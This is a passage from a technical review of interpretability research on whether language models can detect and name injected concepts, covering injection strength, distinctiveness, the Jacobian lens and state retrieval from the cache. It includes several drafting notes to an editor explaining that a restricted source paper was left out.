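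A model's tendency to refuse can also prevent it from reporting a representation that is strong enough to detect. At strength 2, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8% at the same strength, but false claims of detection rose from zero to 7.3%.

### From too weak to too strong

Within a limited range, stronger injections lead to more reports. Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% at strength 2 to about 39% at strength 4. The J-lens swaps described earlier also succeeded more often at double strength.

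A model can sometimes locate injections reliably only within a narrow range of layers and strengths. In the follow-up by Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B located every injection at its best combination of layer and strength. Across all the layers and strengths tested, its accuracy before training averaged 16.8%, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Researchers who tried only one setting could easily conclude that the model couldn't locate injections at all.

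A simple calculation suggests why increasing the strength eventually stops helping. Suppose researchers add a vector perpendicular to the original state and *a* times as long, and the next layer rescales the sum to length 1. The rescaled sum then has a component of *a*/√(1 + *a*²) along the injected concept and 1/√(1 + *a*²) along the original state.

| Relative size *a* | Component along the injected concept | Component along the original state |
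|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds little to the concept's component but cuts what remains of the original state by almost half. The model needs information in the original state to understand the question and write a sensible reply. A very strong injection can therefore make the injected concept easy to decode but still prevent the model from reporting it.

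The calculation also suggests that a model should tolerate stronger injections in a sentence it has read than at the positions where it is writing its answer. Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B fit this prediction. Hahami and colleagues got their best result with a coefficient of 5 on the tokens of one sentence. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports a useful range of 2.0 to 2.6 for steering at every step of the reply, also at layer 2, with the text deteriorating further from 3.5 upward. But that study measured how often the model used introspective vocabulary, not whether it located an injection, so the comparison is only suggestive.

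The apparent upper limit also depends on how researchers count garbled replies. Lindsey counts them as failures. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* leaves them out and gives detection rates only for replies that are coherent or that deny having introspective abilities. Suppose a strong injection garbles 90 of 100 replies and the model claims detection in 6 of the other 10. The detection rate is 6% if garbled replies count as failures and 60% if they are left out. The first rate measures how often an injection leads to a usable report, and the second measures how often the model claims detection when it can still answer.

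The evidence is less clear about the lower limit. Average detection rates can't show whether reports begin suddenly, as global workspace theory predicts, or gradually, as Cleeremans and Jiménez would expect. If each concept had a sharp threshold but the thresholds differed, the average would still rise smoothly. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test each concept many times at closely spaced strengths, but Lindsey used only four strengths, each twice the one before.

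It is also unclear how far these ranges apply to representations that arise naturally. A concept's projection can't be larger than the length of the state that contains it, so no natural feature in a state of typical length can match an injection of twice that length. *Don't Ask* (2026) studies models' numerical ratings of their naturally occurring states. Steering a model along emotional directions changed its ratings as expected. But without steering, a rating often followed the probe for a different concept more closely than the probe for the state being rated, and asking for the rating could disturb that state. A rating can therefore respond to strength when experimenters control it and still measure it poorly in an ordinary conversation.

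---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S12, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. As I noted after the previous section, a tool had marked it "not to be used", under any address, and I found nothing in the new material lifting that restriction. The section therefore omits two results you asked for, workspace loading as a predictor of swap success and the tenfold MLP gain. I can add both if the paper is cleared for use. The swap counts (76 and 101 of 192) come from *J-Space* and are in the previous section, so this section only refers back to them.

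## How distinctiveness separates noticing from naming

A model can notice a strong injection but fail to name it if the resulting state is too similar to other states. Noticing only requires the model to tell an altered state from an ordinary one, while naming requires it to tell the injected concept from all the others that researchers might have injected. Strength should help with both tasks, but distinctiveness should matter mainly for naming.

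### Three measures of distinctiveness

The simplest measure of distinctiveness is the angle between two feature directions. Researchers usually subtract a baseline first, because activations have a large component in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but subtracting (10, 0, 0) from both makes them perpendicular.

The angle between two states' directions doesn't reflect how much each state varies between contexts. A second measure, how well a probe can separate the two states, does. If two concepts have unit-length directions 37° apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension, the best linear probe misclassifies them less than 0.1% of the time. If the directions are perpendicular but the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it misclassifies them 24% of the time.

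The third measure is how sharply a readout peaks on a few words. A method such as the J-lens gives every word a score, and the excess kurtosis of these scores is high when a few of them are extreme. To calculate it, researchers express each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power, average the results, and subtract 3 so that a bell curve has a value of zero. The table shows values for an invented vocabulary of 1,000 words, in which some words score 1 and the rest score 0.

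| Words that score 1 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 995 |
| 2 | 495 |
| 10 | 95 |
| 100 | 5 |

Multiplying every score in a readout by ten leaves its kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis depends on the shape of the readout and not the size of its scores. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a model can choose the right word. A readout split evenly between "dog" and "wolf" has a kurtosis of 495 but gives no reason to prefer either.

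Dehaene and Naccache suggest that Claude's J-space may have high kurtosis because it is a continuous system emulating discrete symbols, which they would expect to produce spiky activity. They argue that high-level conscious processing in humans relies on symbols.

### How overlap leads to confusion

Because overlapping features interfere, a model should confuse concepts more often when their directions are close together. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the direction for "apple" is perpendicular to both, and "dog" is active at strength 1.

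With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every dimension, "wolf" outscores "dog" 19% of the time and "apple" does so 8% of the time. Doubling the injection strength reduces these rates to 4% and 0.2%. If overlap is the main reason models give wrong names, those names should tend to be related to the right one, especially after strong injections.

### Noticing an injection and guessing "apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, examines such mistakes in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked the models Lindsey's question about injected thoughts using 821 concepts, Lindsey's original 50 plus 771 other common nouns.

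The Qwen experiments covered every concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for 61,575 trials. The Llama experiments covered eight layers and nine strengths, but the main results use only four of the strengths, or 26,272 trials. Weaker injections rarely led to detection, and the strongest produced mostly incoherent replies. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
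|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When nothing was injected, neither model claimed to detect anything, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These samples are too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. Qwen detected the most injections at layer 30 but named the most at layer 70.

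"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, and "dog" also ranked high. Even excluding the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the concepts it had received. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

The effect of injection strength supports the separation between noticing and naming. Qwen's detection claims were most credible at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, but "apple" made up more than 85% of its wrong names there, and the wrong names didn't move closer to the right ones. In earlier work, Hahami and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 8B could compare the strengths of two injections, a task that doesn't require naming either one.

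The grading weakens the evidence about wrong names. The grading model was told to be very lenient and to count related concepts as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", so most confusions between neighbouring concepts would have counted as successes rather than wrong names. Even so, Qwen's success rate didn't exceed 13.9% at any layer, so confusions between related concepts can't explain most of its failures.

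Habit may partly explain why "apple" was a popular answer. When asked to "name a word", Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. A model with such a strong habit and weak evidence about the injected concept would often say "apple", even if it had some access to the content. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the same request.

The detection claims may partly reflect a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, the models were about as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had, although they had no evidence about the other model. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection claims were more common than these false claims at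 that layer, so the bias probably accounts for only part of the effect.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers interpreted the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that longer questions about the model itself also reduced detection.

### Testing the naming step

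The models may have registered the content but failed to put it into words. To test whether detection and naming depend on different things, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the name of the injected concept. If the concept was bread, the model appeared to have answered "Bread." for no reason. They then asked the usual question.

This helped with naming more than with detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. In trials without an injection, the odd word never led either model to claim a detection. But the word was visible in the conversation, so the models could have named it without learning anything from the injection. Using a different word from the injected concept would help test whether they did.

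In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it during Qwen's reply. This barely changed Qwen's detection rate. It also made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept for injections at layers 20 to 40, but for injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned it much less often. Many of the correct names at these later layers therefore seem to come from the continued injection pushing Qwen towards the word, the problem Lindsey illustrated with the word "love".

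The timing of the answers also suggests two steps. Qwen's replies often reported a detection from the first token. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. The wrong names may be quick defaults that the injection sometimes overrides before they appear.

The naming step can work better in other models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that process both images and text. In each trial, the model saw an image and had to state what it saw, whether it had received an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7% of injections. It named the exact concept, without also reporting it as visible, in 31.3% of trials.

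A control experiment tested whether the injection simply made Gemma output a word. It used the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, and Gemma named the injected concept only 3.3% of the time. Asking about a thought therefore elicited names that the injection alone seldom produced. Accepting close matches as well as exact names raised the success rate only to 34.7%, so Gemma seldom confused a concept with a similar one.

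Qwen3-VL-8B behaved more like the models in the content-agnostic study. It detected 61.3% of injections but named only 3.3%, fewer than the 8.7% it named when asked for the first word that came to mind. The gap between noticing and naming therefore varies between models.

In one condition, the failure was in reporting. When the question about injection came before the question about the image, Gemma answered "no" to every injection. The researchers then added a direction at layer 45 that made a "yes" more likely. Gemma now reported an injection in 80% of trials and named the right concept in 38.7%, so the content had already been available when it answered "no". With the original order of questions, the same direction mostly produced false alarms, with reported thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". Making a "yes" more likely can therefore reveal a concept that is already available, but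 when none is available, the model may give a default word.

### Choosing from a short list

Detection and naming rates can differ even when the model has equally good evidence for both. Suppose the signal that something is present and the signal for the right concept are each 2.1 standard deviations above their usual level. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the injection 68% of the time. If all the concepts are equally distinct, the chance of naming the right one depends on how many there are.

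| Possible concepts | Correct by chance | Correct with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 93% |
| 9 | 11% | 72% |
| 821 | 0.1% | 15% |

A model that rarely names the concept in response to an open question may therefore still have a fair amount of information about it. Asking the model to choose from a short list is more likely to reveal that information, and it rules out "apple" as an answer if the word isn't on the list.

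In their nine-concept test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for the concept's number on a list. They used the logit lens to read its answer near the end of the network, and repeated each trial with the list in different orders.

With the best of 24 prompts, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. That is enough to narrow nine equally likely concepts down to about three. The model usually identified "programming" (99.9%), "death" (89%) and "truth" (86%), but never "cats" or "bread". An average across concepts would hide this difference.

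These results suggest that some information about content survives. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. A lingering "death" signal could favour the option "death" just as it would favour that word elsewhere. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, although the shuffled numbers rule out a simple tendency to say the injected word.

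The two studies also disagree about whether detection and naming are correlated. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that made detection more sensitive tended to improve naming too (*r* = 0.68). Two larger models showed no significant correlation. The answers carried the most information about the concept under a prompt that gave chance-level detection accuracy, so a model may be able to identify a concept without reliably detecting that it was injected.

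The content-agnostic account is more convincing as a description of how some models answer an open question than as a claim that detection never depends on content. Gemma 3 27B detected some concepts far more often than others at the same strength, and in the study with images it never reported a random vector added at the positions where it was writing its answer. Still, a vector's direction could affect whether a model detects it even if the model doesn't recognise what that direction represents.

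### Ambiguous inputs

Gurnee and colleagues tested how a model handles an input that lies between two concepts by giving it a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other.

Later processing can therefore make a representation more distinct than the input was. A model that names one of the countries may be faithfully reporting the state of its later layers, but its answer leaves out the ambiguity that the earlier layers represented.

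The result resembles the all-or-none access that global workspace theory predicts. Dehaene and Naccache describe it as a quick transition in the J-space to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. But gradual change can also look abrupt, as it can in human learning. Suppose each layer changes a country's share *p* of the representation to *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Over four layers, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and then more than 0.99, although no single layer makes an all-or-none change and the calculation doesn't involve a workspace.

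The experiment also tests which of two concepts a model settles on, whereas the threshold of awareness concerns whether a single stimulus reaches awareness at all. A model that settles on France over Spain could represent France at any strength, and its settling on France doesn't show that it can report it.

Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" and propose more direct tests. One is to show a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If access is all-or-none, the image's J-space representation should switch on suddenly, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily with the contrast. Another is to present stimuli at the threshold and see whether the responses fall into two groups, with few in between. A transformer computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, so researchers would have to vary something other than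 the stimulus, such as the surrounding text.

They also suggest asking a model to hold two concepts in mind at once, because contents that compete for a limited workspace should interfere with each other. In a later analysis they describe, holding a concept in mind during mental arithmetic moderately reduced performance. This is evidence of limited capacity, but a system with limited capacity can still admit information gradually.

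### Concepts without a word

Readout kurtosis measures distinctiveness through the vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that is distinct inside the model but that no single word names. Suppose a probe separates such a concept perfectly from all others, but the J-lens spreads it over 100 loosely related words. In the invented vocabulary above, its kurtosis would be 5, while a concept that matches one word would have a kurtosis of 995.

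Some of these concepts, such as "black hole", do have a name, but it takes several tokens.

A concept with no established name is harder to test, because the model can only describe it and researchers have to decide which descriptions to accept. With one wording of the question, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of images of objects when nothing had been injected. It named associations with the pictured object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. If researchers accept associations like these as correct, they can mistake a plausible guess for a report of an internal state.

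A numbered list can avoid this problem. In the nine-concept experiment, the model answered with a number, so it didn't have to produce the concept's name. Researchers could replace the words on the list with full descriptions, or with sets of examples that share the concept. A correct choice would show that the model can distinguish the concept from the alternatives, provided the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal the answer.

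Some distinct directions may have no usable name because the model can't read them where they occur. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built one direction for each concept from text and another from images. The text direction closest to an image direction represented the same concept only 4% of the time at layer 13, but 67% of the time by layer 53.

Adding text directions at the positions where Gemma processes an image never led it to name the concepts, either as thoughts or as visible objects. At high strength, it still noticed the directions, reporting an injection about as often as it did for random vectors (50% and 49%). When image directions were added at the same positions at layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the absent object in nearly half of trials but almost never reported an injection.

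---

*This note is for the editor, not part of the section.* I did not use S7, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, because nothing in the new material lifts the restriction I described after the two previous sections. The account of the ambiguous-input experiment relies on your brief, which supplied the 38% figure, and on Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, so it lacks design details and follow-up measurements. The section also omits the paper's kurtosis results and its methods for concepts that take several tokens. I can add these if the paper is cleared for use.

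## Stability across layers, words and contexts

A representation can be stable in three senses. It can last through many layers while the model processes one token, last across token positions as the model reads on, or have the same effect in one text as in another. A representation can have one kind of stability without another. A feature for "this word is a verb" may work the same way in every text but be gone by the next word. If a prompt says that "apple" is a code word for "attack", the new meaning may stay active for pages but have no effect in any other text.

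Cleeremans and Jiménez defined stability as how long a pattern stays active. In a transformer, a pattern can be stable across layers, words or contexts. Each kind of stability affects a report differently, so researchers have to measure them separately.

Researchers can measure persistence across layers by tracking a feature's activation at one position from layer to layer. They need a separate direction for each layer, because the direction that represents a concept can change with depth even if the model still represents the concept.

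To measure persistence across positions, researchers can check how often an active feature is still active a few positions later. Suppose two features are each active at four of eight positions, one in the pattern 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 and the other 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Their average strength is the same, but the first is still active one position later in three cases out of four, while the second never is.

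For constancy across contexts, researchers can push the activations along a direction in many different texts and compare the effects.

### Retrieving an earlier state

Attention can retrieve a concept from an earlier word, which might seem to make persistence unnecessary. A transformer's key-value cache stores a key and a value for every position at every attention layer. The key helps determine how much attention the position receives, and the value is the information attention copies from it.

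Attention at a given layer can read only what an earlier position contained at that same layer. Suppose a model with 60 layers represents "ocean" at one word from layer 20 to layer 35, and later layers then overwrite it. A user asks what the model was thinking about, and the model needs 40 layers to work out what the question refers to. By then, attention can read only the later layers' representations of that word, which no longer contain "ocean". The model could still have answered if the concept had lasted a few layers longer, or if attention had copied it to another position before it was overwritten.

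Persistence across layers therefore determines how long the model has to retrieve a concept, and persistence across positions gives it more places to retrieve the concept from. In the toy example of two similar features, the additional places could make up for a weaker signal. Constancy across contexts helps after retrieval, because later layers can more easily learn to turn a direction into a word if the direction means the same thing each time.

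### What the Jacobian lens favours

The J-lens averages over positions and contexts, so it should favour stable directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what it favours.

Suppose we push an activation slightly along a direction *v* of length 1. Let *r*(*c*, τ) be the resulting change in the final-layer vector τ positions later in context *c*, per unit of push. Ostrow and colleagues average this response over lags from 1 to some maximum, and then over contexts. They define three quantities:

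- **Magnitude:** the average length of *r* over all lags and contexts.
- **Lag coherence:** the length of the response after averaging over lags, averaged over contexts and divided by the magnitude.
- **Context coherence:** the length of the response after averaging over both lags and contexts, divided by its average length after averaging over lags alone.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because averaging vectors that point in different directions makes them partly cancel. When we multiply the three quantities, the denominators also cancel:

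magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence = length of *Jv*

Here *J* is the averaged Jacobian. The direction *J* responds to most strongly is therefore the one with the largest product. The second is the one with the largest product among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

A made-up case with two contexts, two lags and a one-dimensional output shows how this works.

| Response in context A (lags 1, 2) | Response in context B (lags 1, 2) | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Product |
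|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lens gives a lower score to a response that reverses between positions or contexts. But it gives a large effect that vanishes after one token the same score as a smaller effect that lasts. Lag coherence measures whether the response keeps its direction, not its size. A strong J-lens direction may therefore be short-lived, and researchers have to look at each lag separately to find out how long its effect lasts.

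### Growth, decay and cancellation

Ostrow and colleagues also derive these preferences from a simplified model of how a small change spreads through a transformer. They treat layers as steps in time and token positions as points in space, and use ideas from Lyapunov theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how small disturbances grow or shrink.

In this model, part of the response is the same in every context and consists of separate modes, each with its own input and output direction. If *T* layers remain, a mode's strength at lag τ is

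exp(*T*χ + τμ + *i*τθ)

The number χ is the mode's growth rate per layer, μ is its growth rate per token, and θ is how far it rotates per token. A mode that grows by 5% at each of 20 layers ends up about 2.7 times as strong.

Averaging over lags favours modes that change slowly from token to token. Over 128 lags, a mode that neither decays nor rotates keeps its full weight. A mode that shrinks by 10% per token keeps about 7% of its weight, and one that reverses sign at every token cancels out.

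The rest of the response depends on the context. If these context-dependent responses to the same input point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel when averaged across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues use η for the upper bound on how much the responses from two contexts overlap. If the context-dependent part is no larger than the shared part before averaging, averaging reduces it to at most √η times the shared part's size, or a tenth if η = 0.01.

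This derivation does not depend on how much a direction varies in the model's ordinary activity. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two perpendicular directions. One has the same effect at every lag and in every context, while the other has an equally large effect whose sign keeps changing. Averaging keeps only the constant one, even if it accounts for just 1% of the variance in activations. This could explain why the J-space holds so little of the variance, and it is another reason to treat stability and size as separate properties.

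The unembedding links directions to words. A word's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions that remain after averaging. A direction gets more weight if the averaged Jacobian responds to it strongly and if its effect on the final layer favours that word. A stable direction whose effects don't favour any particular word would therefore contribute little to a J-lens reading.

### Tests on language models

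Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they used 512 Wikipedia articles to compute a J-lens from the middle layer to the last. They measured the three quantities for the lens's top 50 directions on 80 other texts, including news articles, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes.

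In all four models, the J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones, and all three quantities fell steadily from the highest-ranked direction to the lowest. Other methods, including one designed to find slowly changing features, produced much less orderly rankings. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, also often had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, their effects were as large as those of the J-lens directions after the fifth direction.

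On the Wikipedia articles, the J-lens directions had to score well, because the lens maximises the product of the three quantities by definition. The pattern also carried over to other kinds of text, which is more informative. But Ostrow and colleagues fitted each lens to a single dataset and used only one layer and one range of lags. They tested what the lens selects without asking the models to report anything, so the results don't show what a model can say.

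### Features that persist but keep changing

A second set of tests used small transformers trained on an artificial task, in which Ostrow and colleagues knew exactly what the model had to track. Each sequence depended on three hidden variables, each moving around its own ring of positions. At every step, a variable either continued as before or jumped to a random position. The tokens revealed the variables only some of the time, so the model had to maintain information about them in between.

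When the variables differed only in how likely they were to continue without a random jump (80%, 90% or 95%), the J-lens ranked the most persistent one highest. We would expect this if the lens favoured long-lasting information.

In another version, the variables were equally persistent but moved at different speeds around a ring of eight positions. One stayed still, one moved two places per step, and one moved four places, to the opposite side of the ring. The model could predict the moving variables as well as the still one, since each moved by a fixed amount. But the J-lens ranked the still variable highest and the fastest one lowest, in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

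The J-lens can therefore give a feature a low rank because the feature's effect on the output keeps changing, even if the model tracks it accurately for a long time. A running count might be an example. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for such cases. Each lens rotates the responses at a chosen rate before averaging them, which cancels the rotation of features that change at that rate. On the artificial task, these lenses picked out the variables whose speeds matched the chosen rates. If the standard lens misses a feature, the cause may be only the way it averages, so the miss doesn't show whether the model could report the feature.

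In the test of context coherence, an extra signal in the previous token sometimes reversed the meaning of the current token. The J-lens again tended to rank the variables in the predicted order, but the result was less clear because its readings were noisier and some of its directions represented other things, such as whether the current token had revealed the variables.

For the variable whose meaning was reversed half the time, the theory predicted a context coherence of zero, but the transformer's measured value was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to convert context-dependent information into a form that works the same way in every context. If larger models do this too, they could represent a concept defined in a single prompt along directions they can already put into words.

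### How far an effect reaches

Yan and colleagues measured more directly how long effects last in Qwen3-8B. For each pair of positions, they computed the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. Since squares can't cancel, this captures large effects even when they change sign.

The strongest effects formed the two patterns described earlier, one confined to a position and its near neighbours and the other centred on a few widely connected positions. The short-range pattern was especially prominent in later layers, where the little computation that remains mostly concerns the next word.

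Most positions therefore have no strong effect on much later ones. A concept may be more likely to reach a later report if the model represents it at one of the few positions with wide influence. Where the model represents a concept would then matter as much as how long the representation lasts, although Yan and colleagues didn't test reports.

They also tried to separate the two patterns by building one lens from same-position pairs alone and another without them. Lenses that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at finding important concepts, so the patterns may not correspond to separate mechanisms.

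The two mathematical accounts are hard to compare directly. Ostrow and colleagues start at a lag of one token, so they leave out same-position effects, which are often the strongest in Yan and colleagues' data. They also reject Yan and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, because a few activations in real models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. But the accounts are compatible on persistence, because an average over many future positions can give more weight to effects that point in a consistent direction, even if most of their strength falls within the next few words.

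### Detecting an injection after it has ended

Most concept injection experiments continue the injection while the model reads the question or writes its answer, so they don't test whether the model can retrieve an earlier state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before the question began.

They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a message explaining the experiment, followed by a short prewritten reply. While the model processed this text, they added a concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then removed the vector but kept the key-value cache, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

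The model couldn't infer the injection from its own strange writing, because the earlier reply was the same in every trial. It also couldn't respond to a continuing disturbance, because the injection had already ended. Any effect on the answer had to come from the altered states in the cache.

When the model had only a plain description of the experiment, the injection barely raised the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. With these additions, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

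The control questions partly support this result. On factual questions with clear answers, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. A random vector of the same length also had almost no effect on the question about injected thoughts. But on questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection shifted the answer by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injected thoughts. The injection may therefore have a larger effect whenever the model's answer is uncertain.

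### The same state with different prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, each combining one of four ways of describing the injection with one of five background texts or no background text. They scored each prompt by averaging the model's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one, so chance is 50%.

The best prompt asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning activations. It reached 68% accuracy without a background text and 84% with meaningless filler. The question asks only about content, so the model could answer it without detecting that anyone had intervened.

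The effect of the text on introspection also differed between models. The table shows accuracy when the prompt correctly described the injection.

| Model | No background text | Text explaining introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The text raised Llama's false alarm rate to 97%. The model's overall accuracy implies that it said "yes" on only about 73% of trials with an injection, so it claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none.

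The model read the background text during the injection, so changing the text also changed the stored state. The results therefore don't show that the same state was reportable with one prompt and unreportable with another. A longer text meant more altered positions in the cache, and different texts would have interacted with the injected vector in different ways. Length alone can't explain the improvement in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because filler as long as the text on introspection had only a minor effect when the prompt described the injection correctly.

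When the question was about salience, every background text improved accuracy, to between 72% and 84%. Having more altered positions to retrieve from may have helped, as we would expect from the toy example. Researchers could test this by keeping the text fixed and varying the number of positions where they inject the concept. They could also add unrelated text between the injection and the question to measure how quickly detection declines with distance.

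### What survives in the cache

The prompt also affected which concepts the model could pick from the shuffled list of nine. When the prompt included the accurate description, adding the text on introspection raised the information in the model's answers from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. But results varied by concept. The model gave "death" a probability of only 6% when it was the right answer, although it usually identified "death" with the best prompt.

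High scores for some concepts partly reflect the model's preference for certain answers. With the text on introspection, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when it was correct, but it also gave "programming" an average of 43% across all nine injected concepts. "Love" scored only 39% when it was correct, but its average was 5%, so injecting "love" raised its probability to about eight times that average, which makes its score better evidence of retrieval than it first appears.

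Because the model had to answer with a number, information about the concept must have passed from the earlier message to the answer, even if the model didn't recognise that it came from an injection.

Attention could begin retrieving altered states soon after layer 21, where the injection started. But at the position where the answer would appear, the logit lens showed the injection favouring "yes" only from about layer 48. The effect outlasted the injection itself, and the difference between trials with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62. That difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers, just before the model answered.

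Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested a change made without a concept vector. They used a version of the model whose fine-tuning had made it behave badly on many topics. That version processed the first message, and the original model then continued from its cache. This raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.8 percentage points on questions about the change, compared with 11.9 points on control questions with no clear answer. The altered cache affected the model's answers, but there was little sign that the model could report the alteration.

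---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S2, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. According to my notes after earlier sections, a tool had marked it "not to be used", under any address, and I found nothing in the new material that lifts this restriction. The section therefore omits the layer band, the word-list experiment and the ablation of broadcast heads that you asked for, along with the figures for them in your brief, which come from the same paper. I can add all of this if you confirm that the paper is cleared for use.

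## Information a model uses but does not report

Haiku used a rough estimate of a sum to determine the tens digit but didn't mention the estimate when it explained its answer. Cases like this test the three-property account. If strength, distinctiveness and stability determine what a model can report, it should easily report information that guides its behaviour reliably and for a long time. Most of the experiments below use questions about a text rather than about the model's internal states, so they test whether a model can put information into words at all, which is necessary for a faithful self-report.

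### Writing Spanish and naming French

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish. The researchers gave it several tasks that depended on the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
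| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Whatever kept Claude writing in Spanish seems to have influenced nearly every word choice, lasted for the whole continuation, and been distinct enough to keep the text from drifting into French. But it did not affect Claude's answer when the researchers asked for the name of the language.

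This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a single representation of Spanish guides the writing. Each Spanish word in the passage makes another Spanish word more likely, and attention can draw on all of them, so many weak cues together might keep the model writing in Spanish. The experiment shows that the writing doesn't depend on the J-space entry for the language, but it doesn't identify what the writing does depend on.

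After the swap, the answer "French" is faithful to the J-space but false of the passage. Without the swap, the answer "Spanish" is true, and it matches the process that guides the writing because both depend on the same text. An observer who saw only the normal answers could easily conclude that the model was reporting that process.

### Loading a concept on demand

A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines needs to track the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found that this count guides the model's line breaks but doesn't appear in the J-space until someone asks the model for it.

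The same information can be absent from the J-space during one task and present during another. The question might strengthen a representation that was previously too weak to show up, or it might lead the model to make a second copy in a form it can put into words. The result fits either explanation.

Direct instructions can also put a concept into the J-space. Anthropic told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-space then contained "orange" and "fruits", along with words for the mental act, such as "thinking" and "imagery". When Anthropic told Claude to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers. Neither task showed in the copied sentence. Claude had much more trouble changing patterns outside the J-space on request.

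Claude was less able to suppress a concept than to activate it. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, it was less active than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. Lindsey saw the same pattern with "aquariums", using cosine similarity instead of the J-lens. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear.

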